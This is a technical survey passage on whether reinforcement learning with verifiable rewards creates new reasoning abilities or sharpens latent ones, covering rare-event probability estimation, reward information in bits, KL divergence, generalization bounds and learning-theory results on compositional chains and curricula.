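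The more of a solution a prompt supplies, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence that the ability was already latent in the model. A prompt that contains the full solution will make almost any model produce it, which shows only that the model can copy. The prompt "Let me try: 4 *" supplies one choice and leaves the rest of the arithmetic to the model. If the prompt gave a worked plan for all 50 steps, the model would no longer have to find a plan, only carry it out.

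### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Direct sampling usually gives an estimate of zero for any output much rarer than one over the number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that you can't tell from this zero whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. If each step of a chain succeeds 30% of the time, those probabilities correspond to chains of about 19 and 38 steps. Researchers have several methods for estimating such low probabilities, but each can mislead in a different way.

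Scoring a supplied correct solution token by token takes the least compute of the ways to estimate P, the probability of the behaviour. The solution's probability is a lower limit on P, because other texts could also show the behaviour. For long answers this limit is nearly useless. Even for a correct answer that ProRL itself wrote, it would be only about 10^−1,500. The score also depends on who wrote the solution. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is 2 when the tokens carry one bit each on average and higher when the text is less probable. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ProRL's base model on solutions to competition problems that neither model solved. It was 1.82 on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 8.76 on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4. The base model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so much of the gap probably comes from its familiarity with their style.

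Importance sampling estimates the whole sum. The tester draws answers from a different model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the exaggeration. With k samples y_1, …, y_k from a proposal q, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ_i c(y_i) × p(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x).

If the proposal produces a successful answer 1,000 times as often as the target model does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a success. Angell and colleagues made their proposals by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities around 10^−4 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers count as successes.

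Importance sampling also needs a proposal that covers all the common ways of showing the behaviour. Liu and colleagues took samples from two methods whose proposals were tuned to stories scoring 5 or more for toxicity, and reused them to estimate the probability of a score of 3 or more. Both estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals had seldom produced the milder stories. In another test, on a request involving illegal goods, one of the methods gave an estimate of zero in all five runs, though direct sampling put the probability at 0.25%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, because the search never finds an example. A zero from a sophisticated estimator, like a zero from direct sampling, may therefore mean only that no example was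 found.

Long answers are also harder to handle because the correction p/q is a product over tokens, so a consistent difference of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by switching back to the target model after the opening tokens, so that the later factors equal 1. This helps when the opening decides the outcome, as it often does with a refusal, but it would help less with a composition that can go wrong at any step.

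Liu and colleagues sample from the original model without using a proposal. The model writes many answers in parallel. At intervals, the researchers copy the unfinished answers that look promising, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays correct. An event with a probability of 10^−6 is then split into something like six stages, each with a chance of one in ten. The estimate is right on average however the tester judges what is promising, but a bad judgement makes it very noisy. When the researchers grouped the unfinished answers at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Their best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling on one event with a probability near 10^−5, and its estimates still varied from run to run by more than their average. For a composition, the tester would need a sign of partial progress that appears well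 before the final answer.

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of a behaviour without an example of it. Wu and Hilton split a model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them to make n² artificial samples from n real ones. They describe a case where this kind of reasoning must do better than searching for inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given output, but treating the outputs as random would immediately give the right probability. In their experiments, though, importance sampling was more accurate, and Parulekar and Liu found that the recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

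Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts. They measure the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a small test set, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it to a larger set. The line implies that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the top 1% of prompts reach a probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^−4, the forecast for the top 0.01% is 10^−2.7, or about 0.2%. For the most dangerous prompt in sets of up to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, it depends on which prompts happened to be in the test set, and the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source. It does not justify extrapolating from short chains to long ones, because the failure rate can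 change with depth.

These tools have been tested little on the kind of text the dispute is about. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens from models with at most four layers, and Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before answering. Claims that a base model can't perform a composition still rest mainly on counting successes in direct samples.

### When a low probability is evidence of absence

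Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning adds abilities can accept all these cautions and still learn something from a very low behaviour probability. Even a network with random weights has some chance of writing a proof of any theorem, so a probability above zero is no evidence of an ability. It is more useful to compare the probability with that of blind guessing. In the 50-step example, the model with six weak rivals chooses among seven tokens at each step and writes the right text about 10^22 times as often as random choice among them would. The model with one strong rival writes it about 70,000 times less often than random choice between its two tokens would, because its training has steered it away from the solution.

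The case that a behaviour is absent becomes strong when the behaviour stays negligible under every ordinary prompt and decoding setting. An ordinary prompt states the task, perhaps with a format or an example, without giving away the solution. Suppose a tester writes 25 versions of a problem, draws 10,000 answers to each, allows for odd formatting, and sees no success. By the rule of three, the average success probability over those versions is below about 1.2 × 10^−5. If low temperatures and greedy decoding also fail, then an unlucky wording, a strict checker and a diffuse distribution are all poor explanations for the failure. Nobody with ordinary access to the model could get it to produce the behaviour, and for most purposes that is what it means to lack an ability. Wu and colleagues define accessibility similarly, requiring a success probability above a chosen positive threshold, not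 merely above zero.

Deliberate suppression is the main exception. Safety training makes a model avoid answers it could otherwise give, so a harmful behaviour can be extremely rare under most prompts while the knowledge behind it remains intact. Nobody trains base models to avoid nesting string functions or adding long lists of numbers, so there is less reason to think those behaviours are latent.

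The kind of failure also affects whether lowering the temperature would help. Yuan and colleagues' base model often ignored the nesting altogether, so it seems closer to the model with one strong rival, and a lower temperature would probably make its mistake more common. Prompting the model to work outwards from the innermost function would be another fair test, because the prompt would describe a procedure without carrying out any of the steps.

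## How many bits of selection make a rare behaviour typical

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right half the time, independently of the other steps. It completes a 20-step chain with probability 2^−20, or about once in a million attempts. Training that made the whole chain reliable would make success about a million times more likely, which is only 20 doublings, or 20 bits. Bits can measure how far training has to shift the model's outputs, how much information the rewards carry, and how large a change the model itself needs. These three quantities can differ enormously for the same task.

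The selection bits of a behaviour with probability P are log2(1/P), the number of halvings needed to single it out from the model's outputs. A behaviour that appears in half of all samples takes 1 bit, and one that appears in 1 of every 1,024 samples takes 10. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so twenty steps with probability 0.5 each take 20 bits in total, and ten steps with probability 0.3 each take about 17.

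Yudkowsky (2008) proposed this kind of measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If a fraction p of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. The result depends on what counts as unoptimized. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to compare a solution with what would come easily to them, rather than with random noise. The dispute over reinforcement learning uses a similar baseline, which is what the base model already produces. A proof that random typing would never produce might require only a few bits of selection from a good base model.

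### How far the outputs have to move

A policy is the probability distribution from which a model samples its answers. The usual measure of how far a new policy q has moved from a base policy p is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) × log2(q(y)/p(y)).

This measure is the average number of times an answer's probability has doubled between the base policy and the new policy, taken over answers sampled from the new policy. A halving counts as minus one.

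The simplest way to make a rare behaviour certain is to sample from the base model until an attempt succeeds and discard the failures. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that the KL divergence from the base model is then the negative logarithm of P, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Discarding the failures makes every correct text 1/P times as likely, which amounts to log2(1/P) doublings. The KL divergence in bits is the average number of doublings, so it is also log2(1/P), which is exactly 20 bits for the 20-step chain. No other policy that always succeeds has a lower KL divergence from the base model.

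A policy that succeeds only some of the time can stay much closer. If its success rate is s, its divergence from the base policy is at least

s × log2(s/P) + (1 − s) × log2((1 − s)/(1 − P)).

It reaches this minimum if training multiplies the probabilities of all correct texts by one factor and those of all incorrect texts by another, as in Wu and colleagues' idealised sharpening. With P = 2^−20, the minimum is:

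| Success rate after training | Least KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 bits |
| 10% | 1.5 bits |
| 50% | 9 bits |
| 99% | 19.7 bits |
| 100% | 20 bits |

The figure for 50% is the average number of doublings in probability across the new policy's answers. Half of the answers are correct, and their probability has doubled 19 times, while the other half are failures, whose probability has halved once, which counts as −1 doubling. The average is (19 − 1)/2 = 9 bits.

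Real training usually moves a model further from its starting point than it has to, because it also changes wording, length and style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. At the same average reward, human judges found the two about equally good, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was further from its starting point in KL divergence.

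The same work gives the divergence of best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). OpenAI calculates from this formula that best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to move a policy by 10 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

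The formula is nearly exact when every answer has its own score and n draws almost never contain the same answer twice. A pass/fail check gives all correct answers the same score, so it doesn't meet the first condition. For the 20-step chain, keeping the best of 727,000 attempts gives a 50% success rate and moves the policy by 9 bits, half of the 18 that the formula allows. The actual shift never exceeds 20 bits, however large n is.

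### How much one reward reveals

A trainer who could see the correct choice at all 20 steps would get 20 bits from a single example. A pass/fail reward on the final answer carries far less. Its average information is the entropy of the outcome:

H(P) = P × log2(1/P) + (1 − P) × log2(1/(1 − P)).

When the probability of success P is one half, a pass/fail reward carries an average of 1 bit per attempt, which is the maximum. When P is 2^−20, the average is about 0.00002 bits. A success gives 20 bits but happens about once in a million attempts, and each failure gives only about a millionth of a bit because it was almost certain.

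The number of attempts needed can therefore be exponential in the number of bits. A learner that guesses at one value out of N, and is told only "right" or "wrong", needs a number of guesses proportional to N to find it, although the value contains only log2 N bits. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tested this with 60 small training runs in which models had to memorise a random value. It reports that, as predicted, the number of attempts grew with N under pass/fail rewards but not when the model saw the value itself.

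Checking more often greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If a checker judges every step, and the model can retry from its last correct result, each step takes two tries on average and the whole chain takes 40. Checking after every five steps takes about 128 tries at a five-step block, and checking after every ten steps takes about 2,000 tries at a ten-step block. With a check only at the end, the model needs about a million attempts at the whole chain. Selecting the correct chain takes 20 bits in every case, but checking each step lets the trainer gain them one at a time instead of all in a single lucky attempt. Training in stages of increasing depth reduces the number of tries in the same way. But many tasks have no reliable checker for intermediate results, which is why RLVR so often depends on the final answer.

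### How much information RLVR receives in practice

Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compared these rewards with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each successive token of existing text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the model can learn at most around 16 bits from each token. Ord estimates that it learns nearer 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, once it can predict the easy parts. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass/fail reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long agent tasks with a million tokens per attempt, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

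The limit of one bit per pass/fail reward is a mathematical bound, but the token counts are estimates. Ord based the 10,000 on the published length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and describes the million as a reasonable guess. He warns that a ceiling on the information supplied doesn't show how much a model learns, that some bits are worth more than others, and that partial credit could raise the ceiling. His larger conclusion is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning, because it supplies so little information, can produce great depth on the tasks it trains but little breadth beyond them.

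Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used the same bound to estimate how much capacity an update needs. LoRA leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried about 320,000 bits in total. Even the smallest possible add-on, with 3 million parameters, had room for that, and training it worked as well as training all the weights. By the same count, the DeepSeek run that Guo and colleagues describe received 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts.

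These totals are best read as upper limits, because an attempt yields a full bit only at a 50% success rate. If every problem had a success rate of 1%, the 320,000 attempts would yield about 26,000 bits. The successful run with the small add-on is consistent with the argument but does not measure how much information the model absorbed.

The information in the rewards does not limit how much performance can improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards decided by a coin toss, which they prove carry no information about which answers are correct. Their main subject was OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. One snapshot, from early in mid-training (a late phase that uses more curated and task-focused text), started at 13.5% on arithmetic word problems. Eight runs with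 random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points, and four of them ended between 59% and 77.5%.

Across twelve mid-training snapshots, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. The effect also depended on what the model had already learned. A snapshot from the end of pretraining gained only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from correct ones, so the information in the rewards mattered a great deal for that model.

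In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. After training with random rewards, a snapshot of the model went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, it never rose above 23%. Some of the improvement evidently came from the prompt, which brought out useful habits that random updates sometimes strengthened. Mao and colleagues grant that the model may have learned nothing deeper than a better way of decoding its answers.

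Gains from random rewards are good evidence that an ability was latent, since the rewards could not have taught the model which answers were right. But they don't show that random rewards would bring out a one-in-a-million composition. The mid-training snapshot already solved more than one problem in eight, and a random reward would not favour a rare correct answer when it appeared.

### Bits per output and bits in the policy

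The bit counts so far are for selecting outputs. Selecting a correct answer to one 20-step problem takes 20 bits, so selecting one for each of 1,000 such problems takes 20,000 bits, and doubling the number of steps in each problem doubles the total. Changing the model so that it produces all those answers can take far fewer bits.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers built its skill once, but the program has to find good moves afresh in every game. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the more extreme example of outputting 10 million bits such that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success represents 9,999,999 bits of selection, but a few lines of code can produce one. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would still be very hard for someone who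 could only try random outputs against a tester they couldn't look inside. Similarly, a composition can follow a short rule and still have almost no chance of being found by sampling whole answers.

Suppose a model evaluating nested functions applies the right function to the right input half the time at each step, and otherwise misreads the nesting. Every step would improve if the model reliably followed one rule, which is to evaluate the inner function first, write down the result, and continue outwards. Its chance of success would rise to nearly 1 from 2^−20 at depth 20 and from 2^−40 at depth 40. The same change to the model would move the outputs by 20 bits in the first case and 40 in the second. If the rule were one of about 1,000 equally plausible procedures, specifying it would take 10 bits, and that single specification would cover every depth and every problem.

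Training can also find such a rule at depths where success is common. At depth two, this model succeeds 25% of the time, and each reward carries about 0.8 bits. An update that strengthens the rule there also strengthens it at depth 20, where the model may never have earned a reward. Yuan and colleagues' results partly fit this account. What their model learned from pairs of functions carried over to deeper problems, but much less well at depth five than at depth three.

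Output probabilities can sometimes reveal a shared rule. Between depth 50 and depth 100, the selection required rises only from 7.4 to 8.1 bits for the model that works carefully in 1% of samples, but from 7.4 to 14.7 bits for the one with a 0.903 chance of getting each step right. If the number of bits levels off with depth, this suggests that one early choice governs the rest. Growth in proportion to depth is harder to interpret, since the model may need many separate corrections or just one that applies everywhere.

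Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put a number on the bits in the policy. Their theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for a trained model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. With 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems is no lower than accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty of roughly

√(C × ln 2 / (2m)),

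where C is the compressed size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. With 500,000 problems, an update of 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, gives a penalty of about 10 percentage points. A large update could simply have memorised the training answers, so it earns a much weaker guarantee.

To get the update small enough, Zhu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RLVR and an ordinary LoRA add-on. They then trained a far smaller add-on to imitate the result token by token, and rounded its parameters to five possible values. The final update compressed to an average of about one fifteen-thousandth the size of the original, and the model kept 84–97% of the accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds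 for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same project, puts the size needed at a few kilobytes.

This is strong evidence that the model reused what it learned. The mathematics set alone had 456,285 problems, and storing even one bit for each would take 57 kilobytes. The compressed size is an upper limit on the bits the change needs, since a better encoding might be shorter. This result shows that a small update exists, but not that rewards alone would find it. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the small add-on directly with RLVR, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

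### What rarity does and does not imply about absence

A success probability of 2^−20 means a trainer will hardly ever sample a correct answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model would have to change to give correct answers regularly. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo snapshots that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. The snapshots may have had different success rates on individual problems, and best runs overstate what training typically achieves. Even so, something the average success rate didn't measure strongly affected what training could achieve.

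Rarity is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it seems, but a small update does not prove that the ability was latent. The update's size is measured relative to the base model, and a rule missing from that model can still be short. Zhu and colleagues describe their small updates as giving the model new capabilities that generalise beyond the training data. Someone who favours the sharpening view could argue from the same few kilobytes that the base model must have contained nearly everything already. It would help to know whether the base model ever follows the rule, for example on short problems or when a prompt describes the procedure.

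Rarity is better evidence of absence when the right choice at one step is unrelated to the right choice at the next. If a lock has 20 independent switches, knowing the first five settings doesn't help with the sixth, and no rule describes the combination more briefly than listing every setting. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model of reasoning with this property. Their model already has a fixed set of skills, and training only changes which one it selects at each position in the chain. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that learning what to select at one position has no effect on the others. With 25 skills to choose from, specifying a 20-step sequence would take about 93 bits, and each further step would add 4.6.

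In that setting, the number of bits in the policy grows with depth, like the number of bits per output, and the model does not learn the later steps by practising on short chains. The number of bits in the policy does not grow with the number of problems, because the same sequence works for every input. If each problem needed its own unrelated sequence, it would grow, and a base model that almost never found the right sequence would have little in common with a model that did.

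Most tasks lie between these extremes. Long addition repeats the same rule in every column, so a model that fails on 50-digit numbers may need only a small correction. A difficult proof may combine several largely unrelated ideas, and making a model better at one need not make the others more likely.

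## When rewards on final answers can reach a rare composition: results from learning theory

Even when a small change would make a composition reliable, training on final answers may never make that change. Learning theorists study this problem by proving theorems about simplified models of training. In some of these models, training quickly makes a very rare composition reliable, while in others it eliminates a correct solution that the base model already finds fairly often.

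### Outputs with zero probability

RLVR is on-policy, meaning it trains a model on attempts sampled from that model. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that such training can't discover a correct solution outside the base model's support, which is the set of outputs to which the base model gives a probability above zero. The model never samples such a solution, so it is never rewarded for it, and no update makes the solution more likely. Therefore, in the limit of unlimited attempts, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

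For real language models, this rules out almost nothing, because the softmax gives every permitted text a positive probability. No solution therefore meets the theorem's condition, and pass@k approaches 100% for both models as k grows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace the support with an "empirical support", which contains only the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small cutoff, such as 10^−4. Training with a limited number of attempts is unlikely to sample anything below the cutoff. Wu and colleagues first applied the cutoff to single texts, but almost any long text has a probability below 10^−4, even if the model always answers correctly. A later version of the paper applies the cutoff to the total probability of all correct answers to a question.

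A solution with zero probability stays at zero, but one with probability 10^−9 can become more likely without ever being sampled, because updates on other attempts change the same weights. Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how likely a rare answer can become, but that limit is at least √(2δ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed between the model and its base, in nats. The limit keeps a rare answer below 1% only if δ is under 0.00005, and it rules out nothing once δ reaches 0.5. Raising a success rate from one in a million to 50% takes a KL divergence of at least 9 bits, or about 6 nats, so the theorem restricts only models that have barely changed from their base.

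The later version also shows that idealised sharpening never lowers pass@k for any k. If real training loses more coverage than sampling noise can explain, the cause must be some departure from this ideal. For example, an update that helps on one problem may hurt performance on another.

### How a reward reaches a single step

A theory has to follow the individual steps to explain how training could build a chain that the model has never sampled in full. Barzilai and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of S steps. At each step, the language model picks one of its existing skills, or "tasks", and training changes only these choices. One sequence of tasks always leads to the right answer. The trainer uses only the attempts whose final output passes a checker.

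Whether training makes a choice more common depends on its task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | the model picks this task at this step) / P(success | it picks another task).

Barzilai and colleagues prove that the average change in the task's score after one update is proportional to

P(task | success) × (1 − P(task)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors can't be negative, so the task becomes more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. The whole expression equals P(task | success) − P(task), which is how much more often the task appears in successful attempts than in all attempts.

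Suppose the model picks the right task at some step in 10% of attempts. It succeeds in 4% of those attempts and in 2% of the others, so ρ is 2. The right task then appears in about 18% of the successes, and training on the successes makes it more common. The checker doesn't have to identify which step was right. This share would be the same if the success rates were four in a million and two in a million, because only their ratio matters.

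### When every correct step helps

The main positive theorem requires a clear advantage at every step. The right task must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong task must have a ratio below 1. This must stay true as the right choices become more likely than they were in the base model. The number of updates needed to reach a success rate of 1 − ε is then at most proportional to

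(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²,

where m is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of picking the right task at any step. Doubling the length of the chain makes this bound slightly more than four times as large. The base model's chance of completing the whole chain, which shrinks exponentially with length, does not appear in the formula.

Barzilai and colleagues consider, for example, problems in which each wrong choice multiplies the chance of passing the checker by some factor λ below 1. If the model makes its choices independently, the right task's ratio is 1/λ, however long the chain is. With λ = 0.5, a right choice makes success twice as likely as a wrong one does, whether the chain has ten steps or a thousand. In their simulations, the number of updates needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as the square of the chain's length. They think real reasoning problems resemble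 this case because language models can often reach a right answer despite some wrong steps.

### Parity, where successes carry almost no information

Parity problems have no such structure. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at certain secret positions. The model goes through the row in order, either multiplying each number into a running product or skipping it. If it uses any wrong position or leaves out any right one, its answer is correct for exactly half of all inputs.

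Suppose the base model includes or skips each number with equal probability. A right choice at one step makes a difference only if the other d − 1 choices are right too, which has a probability of 1/2^(d−1). The chance of success is therefore ½ × (1 + 1/2^(d−1)) after a right choice and ½ after a wrong one. Dividing the first by the second gives

ρ = 1 + 1/2^(d−1), so α = 1/2^(d−1).

For a row of 20 numbers, a correct choice raises the chance of success from 50% to about 50.0001%. The bound on the number of updates contains 1/α, so it roughly doubles with every number added to the row. Training time in simulations also grew exponentially.

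The model passes half the time in this problem, so almost every GRPO group would contain both successes and failures, but the successes look nearly the same as the failures. A high pass rate on final answers therefore does not guarantee that training can find the right composition. Barzilai and colleagues consider such extreme cases unlikely in practice, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely.

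### When training moves away from the right solution

A task-advantage ratio can also fall below 1 for the right choice. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and at each step the model writes 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always passes. Writing 2 twice passes only if the prompt is 1, and mixed answers always fail.

Let p be the base model's probability of writing 1 at each step. If the model starts with 1, it has to write 1 again, so it succeeds with probability p. If it starts with 2, it succeeds only if it writes 2 again and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1, the right choice, is therefore 2p/(1 − p) times as likely to succeed as starting with 2, and this ratio is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. With large enough batches, training converges to 100% success if p starts above 1/3 and to 50% if it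 starts below.

At p = 0.3, for example, starting with 1 succeeds 30% of the time and starting with 2 succeeds 35% of the time, so training favours 2. The overall success rate rises from 33.5% to 50%, but the fully correct solution drops from 9% of attempts to almost none. The overall success rate is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/3, so any method that improves it in small steps will move p further from 1/3 on whichever side it starts.

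Barzilai and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why the results of RLVR depend so much on the base model. The example is artificial and relies on a checker that accepts a bad method half the time. But it shows that a trained model's failure to use a solution is poor evidence that the base model lacked it, since the base model here produced the solution in almost one attempt in ten.

### The cost of finding successes

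The theorem about chain length counts only updates, although the trainer in Barzilai and colleagues' model samples attempts at every prompt until one passes. In practice, the failed attempts can take most of the compute.

Take the problem in which each wrong choice halves the chance of passing, and suppose the base model makes the right choice half the time. Each step then multiplies the success rate by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The table compares how the bound on updates grows, ignoring its logarithm, with the average number of attempts needed to find one success before training:

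| Chain length | Updates, relative to length 10 | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 315 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.8 million |
| 100 | 100 | 3.1 trillion |

Successes become more common as training proceeds, so later updates need fewer attempts, but the first update has to use successes from the base model. The proof uses batches whose size also grows with about the square of the chain length, so the total number of successful attempts grows with about the fourth power. This is far slower than exponential growth, but each early success still requires the amount of sampling shown in the last column.

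Conditions that reduce the number of updates needed can also make successes rarer. If any mistake is fatal, λ is zero and the task-advantage ratio is infinite, which is the best case for the theorem, because a success then shows the right choice at every step. But success is also rarest in this case, at one in a million for 20 steps. If a wrong choice reduces the chance of passing by only 10% (λ = 0.9), the bound on updates is five times as large as for λ = 0.5, but the base model completes a 100-step chain about once in 170 attempts, compared with once in 3 trillion for λ = 0.5. Outcome rewards are therefore most practical when the problem tolerates some errors, or the model can repair them, and right choices still have a noticeable advantage.

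### Coverage and the limits of clever exploration

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how far a trainer can improve on repeated sampling by exploring more cleverly. The limit is stated in terms of a "coverage coefficient", the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. This is different from the share of problems a model solves. The best policy is the one with the highest reward after a penalty for moving away from the base model. If that policy always succeeds and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, the coefficient is 1/P, which is about a million for a chain of 20 steps that each succeed half the time.

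Foster and colleagues count the answers that an algorithm samples separately from the answers that it sends to the checker. Some existing algorithms deliberately look for informative answers, and the number of checks they need doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient. The number of samples is harder to reduce. In the worst case, an algorithm must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

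e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)) and the coverage coefficient,

where β is the strength of the penalty and d is the number of trainable parameters. When the penalty is weak and d is large enough, the coverage coefficient sets the limit unless it is itself enormous.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes a number of attempts about equal to the coverage coefficient. Or it can try different parameter settings until one makes the answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with d.

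Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm called SpannerSampling. The number of answers it samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, but the number it checks does not depend on the coefficient, because it checks only answers that differ enough from those already checked. This helps when each check takes a lot of time or money, as with human judges or slow formal proofs. It doesn't help much when the main problem is that the right answer never appears.

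The lower bound applies to the worst case in a simplified setting, where the model's internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights on top of them. The setting also has only one prompt, so the model has no easier problems to learn from. The theorem therefore shows that some rare answers are unavoidably hard to find, but a rare composition that shares its steps with common ones is not necessarily one of them.

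Even for a single problem, an algorithm can need far less work if it explores one step at a time. Foster and colleagues prove that a token-level coefficient can replace the one for whole answers if a token-by-token model of a suitable form can represent the best policy. For the 20-step chain with one token per step, the coefficient would be 2 instead of a million. The algorithm must be able to return to a partial answer and try different continuations.

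### Curricula that divide the cost into stages

A curriculum applies the same idea to training by ordering problems from easy to hard. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, analyse a base model that chooses among about d equally likely options at each step. The model completes a k-step chain and ends it in the right place with probability about 1/d^(k+1). They compare training on the full chain with two curricula. One begins with a one-step chain and adds a step at each stage. The other supplies most of a correct solution as a hint and shortens the hint at each stage. In both, the model has to learn only one new choice at a time.

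Ignoring constants and logarithms, training directly on the full chain takes at least d^(2k+2) samples, while either curriculum takes at most (k + 1) × d². The exponent for direct training is twice what you would expect from the success probability alone, because wrong chains sometimes reach the right answer by luck, so training has to detect a small difference among noisy rewards. In a simulated parity problem with eight numbers and three secret positions, both curricula converged with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million.

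The lower bound for direct training applies to plain gradient descent on the rewards. Bu and colleagues note that it does not cover methods such as Gaussian elimination, which can solve parity by treating many examples as simultaneous equations. In their general condition, a curriculum helps if its stages take less work in total than the original problem. If direct training takes C^L units of work and each of L stages takes C, the total drops to L × C. One stage with a large jump in difficulty can remove most of the saving, because that stage then accounts for most of the total.

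The curricula also need more information than a reward on the final answer provides. A curriculum that adds steps gradually needs a checker for the intermediate results, and one that shortens hints needs correct partial solutions. With a checker for intermediate results, training may not be necessary. Bu and colleagues prove that a search procedure can find the correct chain by sampling from the unchanged base model, and in simulation it needed 1,410 checks instead of 251,410. A supporter of the sharpening view could take this as evidence that the composition was latent. An opponent could answer that the checker supplied the composition one step at a time and the base model only proposed options.

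In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the model's own performance to choose which problems it trains on, so nobody has to rank them in advance. They prove that this "autocurriculum" improves on standard methods for both reinforcement learning and imitation of worked solutions, without assumptions about how difficult the problems are. For imitation, it needs exponentially fewer worked solutions, because the teacher provides them only where the model struggles. This saving requires a teacher who can solve the problems, so it does not explain how to find a first success on problems that nobody can yet solve.

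Short problems can help even without a teacher or a checker for intermediate steps, because each has its own final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies tasks where a model must follow connections through a graph. According to Bu and colleagues' summary, training converges quickly if the data include a substantial share of short problems, and the resulting model also handles longer ones. With only long problems, the training signal becomes exponentially weak. This result depends on the model using the same procedure for short and long problems, so it would not hold in Barzilai and colleagues' model, where each position has a separate choice.

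## Synthetic tasks where training on short compositions exceeds the base model's coverage

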